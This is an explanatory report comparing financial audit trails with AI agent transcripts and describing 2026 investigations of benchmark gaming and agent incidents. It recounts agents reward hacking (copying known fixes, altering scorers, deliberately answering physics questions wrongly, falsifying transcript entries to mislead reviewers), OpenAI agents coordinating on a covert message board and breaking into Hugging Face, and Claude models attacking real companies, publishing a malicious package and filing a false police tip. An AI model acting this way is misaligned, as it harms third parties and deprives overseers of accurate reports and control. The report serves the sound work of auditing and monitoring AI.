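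The share of reports that anyone read could be higher or lower than the share counted as opened. Portal users can download 5,000 reports at once, and the tax agency's system counts a report as opened whenever someone loads a page that includes it, so some of those reports may go unread. But investigators can read a report's main details on the portal's search results screen without opening it.

GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports, perhaps by raising the threshold, which dates from 1972. If the threshold had risen with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut filings by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

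The share of reports opened doesn't measure their value well, however, because investigators mostly use them to look up people they already suspect. An estimated 96% of the agencies with direct access used the reports between 2021 and early 2024, and 47% searched them as standard practice in every case. In 2023, agencies opened 52% of the reports naming more than 50 people, a far higher share than for other reports. Reports with many names turn up in more searches, and some officials complained that they often produce false matches.

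These cash reports help much more with reconstructing wrongdoing than with detecting it, and few investigations begin with one. GAO found that about 35 tax agency cases a year did so between 2020 and 2022, when businesses were filing roughly 18 million reports a year. Few other agencies count such cases. CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* reports that in fiscal year 2025, nearly 67% of the tax agency's criminal investigations had a main subject who was named in a cash report. Only 11.7% began with a bank filing of any kind, including the separate reports that banks make about suspicious activity.

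Cutting the number of reports would therefore deprive investigators of some useful records. In nearly half of the investigations that IRS criminal investigators opened in 2025, the main subject had a cash report for less than $20,000, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. But many of those people may have appeared in other records too. An estimated 90% of the agencies in GAO's survey could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% thought they would have been about as efficient.

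The reports also change behaviour, although hardly anyone opens them. Officials told GAO that criminals know about the rule and try to avoid it, for example by splitting a large deposit into several smaller ones. Banks must report such splitting as suspicious, and they recorded more than 900,000 instances in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. The review rate understates a criminal's risk, because a report that nobody opened when it was filed can still turn up in a search for his name years later.

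### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail, the largest log of financial conduct in the United States, covers share and options trading. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share indices lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes and then recovered. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, found that the available records were not good enough to reconstruct the day's orders. In 2012 it ordered the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees brokers, to build the audit trail. They reported that it was fully working in July 2024.

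The trail records each order from when a customer or firm places it, through any changes and transfers between trading venues, until it leads to a trade or is cancelled. Cancelled orders matter because of spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about supply or demand by placing orders he intends to cancel. An older system that regulators still use contains only completed trades, so it omits the misleading orders.

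In 2016, the SEC expected the consolidated audit trail to take in 58 billion records a day. In 2024 it took in about 611 billion per trading day, or 154 trillion over the year, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The cost also grew, from an estimated $55.8 million a year to a 2025 budget of more than $248 million, but that is still less than $2 per million records at the 2024 volume. Reading the records is the expensive part, as it is at the invented company. A screen that wrongly flagged 1% of individual records would produce about six billion false alarms a day, so a useful screen has to flag whole patterns of trading instead. The trail makes that easier by linking all the records of an order.

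FINRA (2026) uses the data to look for spoofing, insider trading and front running, in which a broker trades ahead of a customer's order, and to decide which firms to examine and what to ask them. FINRA told the SEC that the trail had "undoubtedly strengthened" the detection of fraud and manipulation, but FINRA is not a neutral judge, since its subsidiary runs the system. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* reports that the SEC has cited the trail's data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million front-running scheme. This shows that the data has been used as evidence, but not that it first raised suspicion of the scheme.

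Since 2025, the SEC has been making the trail smaller and cheaper, under pressure that came partly from critics of its collection of personal data and from the firms that helped pay for it. In January 2026 the SEC approved a change that ended the collection of customers' names and addresses. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer's trades across several brokers, but they have to ask the brokers who the customer is.

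In July 2025, a federal appeals court rejected the SEC's arrangements for funding the Consolidated Audit Trail. The SEC then allowed the trail's operators to delete data more than five years old (InvestmentNews, *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback*). In March 2026 it lowered that limit to three years and approved a spending cap (RegAlert, *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs*, 2026). The trail's 2026 budget fell to about $156 million.

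In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether it should abolish the trail. It decided against that, and on 20 November the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the system and pay its own costs with money from Congress. The proposal would require exchanges and brokers to keep their own records of what they report for at least three years, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*.

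Keeping records for three years is enough for a screen that runs every day, but it may not be enough for an investigation that starts late. If UBS had deleted its chats after three years, it would have been erasing its traders' 2005 requests in 2008, when the first newspaper articles about LIBOR came out.

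## What does an AI agent's log contain, and has reading it exposed gaming?

An AI agent's transcript records what the agent did and usually some of its written reasoning, whereas the Consolidated Audit Trail follows a share order from start to finish but does not record why anyone placed it. Since 2025, researchers have read thousands of transcripts from benchmarks, the sets of tasks developers use to compare AI models, and have found many scores that the agents had not earned.

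### One run, from instructions to score

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks taken from the history of real software projects. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It had to extend Ansible, a tool for managing computers, with a function that picks a usable setting for language and characters.

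A transcript opens with instructions covering the task, the available tools and any general rules. The agent then works in a loop in which the model writes some reasoning and calls a tool, the surrounding software carries out the call, and the model reads the result before deciding on its next step. In the Ansible run, the agent searched the project's version history for the file it was supposed to write. It found a later change in which Ansible's own developers had solved the same problem, and it read the whole solution.

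The agent finished by submitting a set of code changes, and the scorer gave it full marks. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that a log also include the scorer's input, rules and decision, because scorers make mistakes too.

The score alone could not have exposed this run. Luo and colleagues removed the later change from the history and ran the same model again. This time the model wrote the function itself, and the scorer also gave that submission full marks.

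The tool calls and their results matter most for telling the two runs apart. A command shows that the agent searched, and its result shows whether the agent found the answer. Luo and colleagues also compare the result with the submission to see whether the agent used what it found. As *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) points out, an exposed answer does not invalidate a run in which the agent never used it. The instructions also matter, since reading the history is ordinary work if the task allows it.

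Luo and colleagues call a run gaming only if the transcript shows a concrete way around the task, a knowing choice to take it, and a link to the score. One agent that was supposed to write a test file met all three criteria. It fetched the project's own version from the internet, asked for the "verbatim" source and reproduced the expected values. Another agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file when the task required an existing one, and the scorer still passed it. They counted that pass as unearned but not as gaming, because nothing suggested that the agent had meant to exploit the scorer.

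Judging intent this way is not easy. Two of the researchers separately labelled 39 transcripts. They agreed on 34 when deciding only whether the agent had earned its pass, and on 31 when they also had to distinguish gaming from other unearned passes.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an attempt at gaming only if the agent's commands show its purpose, for example by editing the program that collects the results. Written reasoning can support a finding but is never required, because some models reveal much more of it than others.

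Evidence of gaming may be a tiny part of the transcript. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) assembled 169 transcripts of agents gaming research tasks, 128 of which had the gaming inserted artificially. The median transcript had 264 commands and more than a million characters, and the median number of gaming commands was one.

### Scores that were wrong in both directions

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of agent logs and compared their findings with reports from other evaluators. Some scores were too high because agents had looked up the answers, taken shortcuts or altered the scoring code. In several cases, agents researching factual questions on the web found the benchmark's data, noted that they had found "a benchmark for testing AI systems", and copied the answers.

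Other scores were too low because tools were missing, the scoring was faulty, or agents refused the task or underperformed on purpose. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the scorer accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers and understated the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%.

Their own case study was on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline. The agent looks up bookings, makes changes and follows a written policy, while another AI model plays the customer. The usual measure is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five, which averaged 20.8% across thirteen models.

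The researchers first looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks where stronger agents did worse than weaker ones, since a faulty task can produce either pattern. They gave two AI models the instructions, the transcript, the submission and the official answer, and asked whether the scorer should have passed the run. They then checked each task by hand and judged 25 of the 50 to be faulty. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the scoring. The average success rate on the remaining 25 tasks was 40.0%.

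This case study did not look for gaming. The reviewing procedure went no further with any run the scorer had passed, so it could only find scores that were too low. The main result is still fairly solid, because 20 of the 24 tasks that Amazon researchers had separately flagged as faulty were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list.

The logs also showed a difference between two models with similar scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo. Customers who pushed for an exception persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the policy roughly four times as often.

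### Would better benchmarks make the logs unnecessary?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that even a properly built benchmark can leave something for log readers to find, because nobody can foresee every shortcut, particularly in long tasks. Luo and colleagues' repairs support this. On one task they blocked access to the hidden test through the version history, but another copy remained elsewhere on the system, and an agent read it in one of seven new runs. They found the leak only by running agents on the repaired task and reading the logs.

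Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will do elsewhere. This is their answer to another objection, that an agent shows real ability when it wins by finding an unexpected shortcut. An agent that copies the published fix for an old bug may be resourceful, but it will have no fix to copy when the bug is new.

The hardest objection for Kirgis and colleagues is that AI reviewers bring back the original problem, since someone then has to evaluate the reviewers, and so on without end. The researchers do not claim to escape this, but they argue that imperfect reading still yields evidence that a score cannot contain, at a reasonable cost. The strength of that reply depends on how accurate AI reviewers are.

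### How many scores were inflated, and by how much

The amount of gaming found in transcripts varies widely between benchmarks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, described models that altered tests or scoring code, or obtained the answer that the scorer used to check their work. Luo and colleagues report that METR found gaming in 30.4% of runs by OpenAI's o3 model on one set of tasks and in 0.7% on another. They suggest that agents may have gamed the first set more because the agents could see how it was scored.

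Late in 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched logs it had collected earlier for other purposes. In the logs for 498 software bugs, its staff confirmed two cases in which o3 had read a newer version of the code, and five in which OpenAI's o4-mini had passed the tests without properly fixing the bug. On 40 security puzzles, GPT-5 found solutions online three times and o3 once. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried at least once to guess a puzzle's secret answer, but none succeeded. CAISI warned that its search tool could have missed cases.

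By June 2026 the counts on some benchmarks were far higher. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an AI reviewer read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The reviewer, which could not see the scores, judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known fix, mostly from the public web. When Jain's team at Cursor, which makes programming tools, blocked the version history and most internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, a result the company had no commercial reason to publicise.

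Opus 4.8's score fell less than the amount of copying might suggest. If it could have solved none of the copied bugs by itself, its score would have dropped to about 32%, but it apparently solved most of them once copying was impossible. The transcripts showed that the agent copied, but only a new test could show how much the copying had raised its score. Enron's documents had likewise proved that the load-shift scheme existed without showing whether it worked.

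Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 passing transcripts from five benchmarks. The largest changes came on SWE-bench Pro, where they counted a task as gamed if the model had gamed it in any passing attempt.

| Model | Developer | Tasks compared | Share gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 36 | 11% |
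| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 96 | 0% |

The sharp falls at the end may not mean that the newest models are more honest. Luo and colleagues had not given every model the same access to version history and the internet, and they decline to attribute the falls to better behaviour. The count also excludes failed runs. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had gamed 12 of those 13. That explains only a little of the change, because on the 36 tasks that both models passed, the share gamed still fell from 67% to 11%.

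Reviewers sometimes detect gaming but cannot work out what the score would have been without it. In June 2026 METR estimated how long a task, measured by the time a person needs, GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports an estimate of about 11.3 hours if runs with cheating count as failures, METR's usual rule, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Leaving those runs out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR (2026) said that it did not consider any of the three estimates robust, and that it had detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

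Poolside, a company that develops AI models for programming, removed leaked version history from its benchmarks and then checked its evaluation runs with an AI reviewer and by hand. In its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), Poolside says it found no significant gaming, but it was reviewing its own product.

### What people labelled by hand

AI reviewers did much of the reading behind these counts, so transcripts labelled by people are valuable for comparison. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) drew 456 transcripts from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks. Each transcript's contributor proposed a label, three annotators independently reviewed it under the same written rules, and the team settled disagreements. The team did not assume the benchmarks' own labels were correct, because benchmarks differ on matters such as whether a failed attempt counts as gaming.

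The researchers found gaming in 314 of the 456 transcripts, or 69%. That percentage is not an estimate of how common gaming is among all runs, because they selected the transcripts and included some in which people had deliberately elicited gaming.

The annotators also marked where gaming occurred in each run, and the median first attempt came 60% of the way through, usually after legitimate work. A reader who followed Dubois and colleagues' advice to read only the beginning and end of some transcripts could easily miss the gaming.

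### What prompted anyone to look

Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how a model in training gained 20% over one weekend on SWE-bench Pro. Its score of about 64% would have topped the public rankings, ahead of much larger models. The model had made no such jump on other benchmarks, so the staff suspected gaming before anyone had read a log, and they soon found the leak. Police in Victoria and the staff of Wells Fargo also had suspicious totals, but they took years to follow them up.

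Some benchmarks now review runs even when their scores aren't suspicious. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) used an AI reviewer to rate how suspicious each of its 1,300 runs was, from 0 to 1. Terminal-Bench, whose tasks agents complete by typing commands, requires a transcript for every passing run that a company submits to its rankings. An AI reviewer reads every transcript, and gamed runs score zero. Terminal-Bench changed the scores of several runs to zero because an agent called ForgeCode had downloaded the solution from the internet into its own notes.

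Terminal-Bench treats cheating by the people who submit an agent as a separate offence. One company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent's program. To catch such cheating, Terminal-Bench relies on automatic checks of the submission and other users, as well as the transcripts.

### How far to trust the written reasoning

Sometimes the reasoning includes an explicit plan to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes OpenAI models' plans to game their tests during training. One plan was to make a checking function always return "true". Another was to have the program skip the real work, and it ended with "Let's hack."

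The reasoning can also explain a result that would otherwise look innocent. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would be penalised, so it should deliberately answer incorrectly. From the score alone, an evaluator would conclude that the model was weak at physics. FERC's staff lacked this kind of evidence about Sempra.

Reasoning isn't always this frank. Rogero cites a benchmark in which 72% of gaming episodes came with an explicit rationale. Models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. According to CAISI, o3 downloaded the official fix for a bug it was supposed to solve and wrote that it was doing so for "a lesson". We can't tell from the words alone whether that was an excuse or how the model represented the step, but the download is clear evidence of gaming either way.

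What an agent writes about its work can also be false. Luo and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to find a work of art on a published list. The web page returned only the first words of the article and none of the list, but the agent wrote, "The article states it directly," and claimed to have verified everything. A reviewer would have had to compare the agent's words with the tool's result to see that they were false.

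An agent's written reasoning is therefore good evidence of gaming when it describes a plan that the agent's commands then carry out. The absence of such reasoning is much weaker evidence of honesty. Rogero notes that written reasoning can also become less informative while the gaming continues.

### Compared with the traders' chats

An agent's transcript is in some ways a much fuller record than the banks had. Some of UBS's traders made requests aloud, which an agent that acts only through recorded tools cannot do. The transcript lists the instructions, commands, results and submission in order, whereas FERC's staff never found a reliable way to match Enron's trades to its schemes.

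But a trader's chat includes another person. Connolly's colleague replied with what he had submitted, which tied the request to the submission. Most of the agents in these benchmarks worked alone, though the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 had found ways to message one another. Investigators also cannot interview an agent as Comrie's team interviewed police officers. They can ask the model why it did something, but it will write a new explanation that may have no connection to what happened in the run.

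The transcript of one run also contains little evidence of what the agent stood to gain. Investigators could use a UBS trader's contracts to calculate what a basis point was worth to him. An agent's tendency to pursue a high score comes largely from its training, which is recorded separately, and usually only the developer has those records.

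## What happened when AI companies searched their own logs in 2026?

Researchers can count gamed benchmark runs only when someone gives them the transcripts. AI companies generate far more logs while training and testing their models, and outsiders rarely see them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each searched their own logs after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had collected evidence of its agents' behaviour for two months before it understood what they were doing. Anthropic found break-ins by its own models, and the record of one had been in its files, unread, since January.

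### The alerts at OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use a specified weakness to break into a piece of software. An agent proves success by retrieving a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, and OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass, which OpenAI classes as reward hacking.

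The agents had picked up some of the habits earlier. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note on an internal server that supplied agents with software, asking for the file. Other agents found such notes and left their own, and the server became a message board. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board and saw internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI's report describes no response to this.

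On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines. They knew this two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, though people who run a hacking test may well expect its agents to probe their surroundings.

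The agents carried on, and late on 4 July their heavy use of the server crashed it. After an alert on 5 July, responders found unauthorised accounts and add-on programs, which meant an intruder had administrator-level control. OpenAI took the server offline, saved its contents and brought a rebuilt version online within hours. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incidents still did not know about the message board or why it mattered, although responders had identified it eight days before the second alert. Barclays' warnings about LIBOR had stalled similarly inside the Financial Services Authority in 2008.

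By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in the accounts that ran the server. The alert again led responders to an ExploitGym run, but they did not connect it to Hugging Face until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's server.

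All three alerts came from tools that monitor networks and servers, and none depended on reading what the agents wrote. OpenAI had AI models that read agents' reasoning, but it had mostly used them to check its staff's coding agents, not research runs like these. It says the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the people who built the monitoring knew which incident they wanted it to catch.

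Even with earlier alerts, OpenAI would have needed to respond differently than it did on 27 June. It now expects staff to pause the activity behind a serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It has conceded that it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

After the incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning and actions recorded in millions of past runs. Cheating had become more common over the training runs that led up to the incident, and most of it was the familiar kind, such as finding answers on public websites or in version history. In one run, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. OpenAI says that hindsight helped it detect more of this kind of behaviour, so it found gaming that its training process had rewarded without the company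 noticing.

The search also showed that counting incidents without considering their severity could have misled OpenAI. During one training run, agents contacted each other without permission at a roughly steady rate, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

### An outside team reads 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits, and the team used about $400,000 worth.

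The team received more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. It began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. After the team noted that this material was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search for ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board. That search produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had, bringing the team's total to about 1,300.

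About 1,200 agents had used the shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. When one agent found the board, it wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

The transcripts suggest a different motive from the one in OpenAI's report, which describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents on the board had worked out within hours how to generate the flag for any of their tasks, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues therefore think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This explanation fits the evidence better, because agents that could already generate the flags had little reason to steal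 them.

As far as the team could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. But the agents expected a reviewer, so they researched ways to mislead it. About 7% of the transcripts contain entries that agents falsified.

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. If reading 2.5 million tokens takes 100 hours, one person would need about 65 years of full-time work to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. The team used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. This came to about $300 in credits per transcript, but the credits also covered analysis of the messages.

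The AI reviewers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made some serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding label, but did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

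Wijk and colleagues say that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have caught it. They expect that other errors remain and think a person with enough time would have avoided most of them, but they say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

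To estimate how much the transcripts covered, the team drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured a little over 90% because many had gaps. Few investigators can measure coverage this well, and the team could do so only because the board was a separate record of what the transcripts should contain.

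The estimate provides little information about agents that never used the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. An agent that cheated alone would have left no message to trace, and a search for transcripts that mentioned the board would have missed it.

OpenAI set the dates for the inquiry, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the team. Nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The inquiry did not cover the May message boards, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or OpenAI's handling of the incident. The account of the alerts, including the 27 June advice to let the run continue, therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements.

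OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. It limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the team's private report had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the removals they point out, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

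### Six runs among 141,006

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company stopped all such tests that day, after finding transcripts in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed.

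In each test, Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional organisation's computers. Claude was told it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped after identifying the target as real.

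These runs are less clearly metric gaming than OpenAI's. The instructions set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, and the models were still trying to complete the exercise. But Anthropic faced the same problem of finding a few harmful runs in a huge collection.

Anthropic had the transcripts all along, but *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that for most tests the company had only run automated reviews on a sample of them afterwards. With random sampling, it would have needed to review about 55,000 of the 141,006 runs for a 95% chance of including at least one of the six.

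The July search worked quickly because Anthropic knew to look for contact with the internet in runs that should have had none. It could not have relied on complaints from the victims. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic had already used its logs to catch reward hacking in training. In February 2026 it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it discarded three days of training. By spring, however, Anthropic was producing training environments (the tasks and software in which a model practises) faster than it could vet them. Software flagged suspect environments, but a person had to judge each flag, and faults appeared faster than staff could filter or fix them.

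In April Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated those only after fixing them. Some flawed environments still stayed in training longer than they should have, because human reviewers had dismissed the software's correct flags as false alarms.

### The case from January

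In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its July search had missed. One contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic explained in its 9 September post that it had used an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The January run was apparently not among the 141,006 runs in the July search, so reading all of them would not have revealed it.

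Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken people about 1.5 million hours at ten minutes each. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

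Anthropic found the January incident first and ran its larger search afterwards, more as a check for similar cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reverses this order when it says that an exercise on this scale "still took until August to find a January incident".

The search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it had good recall, but four is a small test. A search that finds only two-thirds of such incidents would still find all four about one time in five. Anthropic also knew what those incidents looked like when it designed the search.

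### Whether to believe Claude's explanations

Anthropic's view of the incidents changed between July and September. In its July post, it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its main evidence was that Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic thought this belief was arguably reasonable, since it had told the models they had no internet access. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

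Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous.

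The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the run without the context, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Several times in the original transcript, the model had responded to signs of the real internet by writing that its next step would work either way. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased, meaning that it interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

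Rerunning the other models also changed what their transcripts seemed to show. In July, Anthropic had cited the internal research model's decision to stop as one reason for cautious optimism. When researchers restarted that model from earlier points, it usually continued the attack, so its stopping in the original run had been a lucky outcome. Opus 4.7 had attacked a company it knew was real, assuming the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

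Claude's explanations could also mislead an AI reviewer. When Anthropic tried one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. After the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its instructions, actions and results, the system flagged about 50%.

Anthropic ran all of these experiments on its own models. It has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period and to staff who may share confidential information.

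Two later METR publications about Anthropic are separate from that investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's own document and did not examine transcripts. METR's report of 5 November concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

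### How long each discovery took

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases, which it considered less serious. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, where it submitted a false tip claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), a hostile blog post that relays the police's dates, says that the tip arrived on 18 July and that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. Anthropic told the police nine days later.

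The tip became known after Anthropic had announced the results of its search of 481 million transcripts. Either that run was not among them, or it was not rated serious enough to report. The model was supposed to be using the web, so a search for unexpected internet access would not necessarily have flagged it.

| What happened | When | When the company found out | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
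| OpenAI's agents start a message board | 12 May | About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using it | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's agents take control of an internal server | 26 June | 5 July | The server failed | 9 days |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced an incident, then OpenAI investigated an alert of its own | 7–9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR | About 7 months |
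| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July | Anthropic searched after OpenAI's disclosure | About 3 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 submits a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic found it | 72 days |

The dates for the message board make OpenAI look better than they should, because the leaders who handled incidents still did not know about it in early July. OpenAI discovered the other two events within about nine days, helped by a server failure and an announcement from the victim. Anthropic got no such alert from the organisations its models attacked, and its delays lasted months.

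Outsiders sometimes noticed the effects of an agent's actions without knowing the cause. PyPI's security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package in less than an hour, and a spam filter at the Philadelphia police caught the false tip. Neither discovery led anyone to Anthropic, whose transcripts explained what had happened.

According to The Next Web, outside researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed. The research group Transluce found that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had made a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Department of Education's website, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

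The table includes only cases that someone found and made public, so it can't show how long a typical case goes unnoticed. The Next Web points out that a company's legal duty to report an incident begins only when the company knows about it.

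## How well do AI reviewers read the logs of other AI systems?

OpenAI, Anthropic and their outside investigators all relied on AI reviewers in 2026 because there were too many transcripts for people to read. Wijk and colleagues caught several serious mistakes in their reviewers' work, but a few known mistakes are not enough to calculate an error rate. To measure one, people have to judge the same transcripts and compare their judgments with the AI's, as several teams did in 2026.

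### Setting up a reviewer

An AI reviewer is usually an ordinary AI model given written instructions and a transcript. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a typical set of instructions. They contain, in order, a general description of reward hacking, a paragraph on how the scorer works that does not reveal the particular loophole, a list of behaviours that count as manipulating the scorer, a scale from 0 to 10, and the task with the agent's response.

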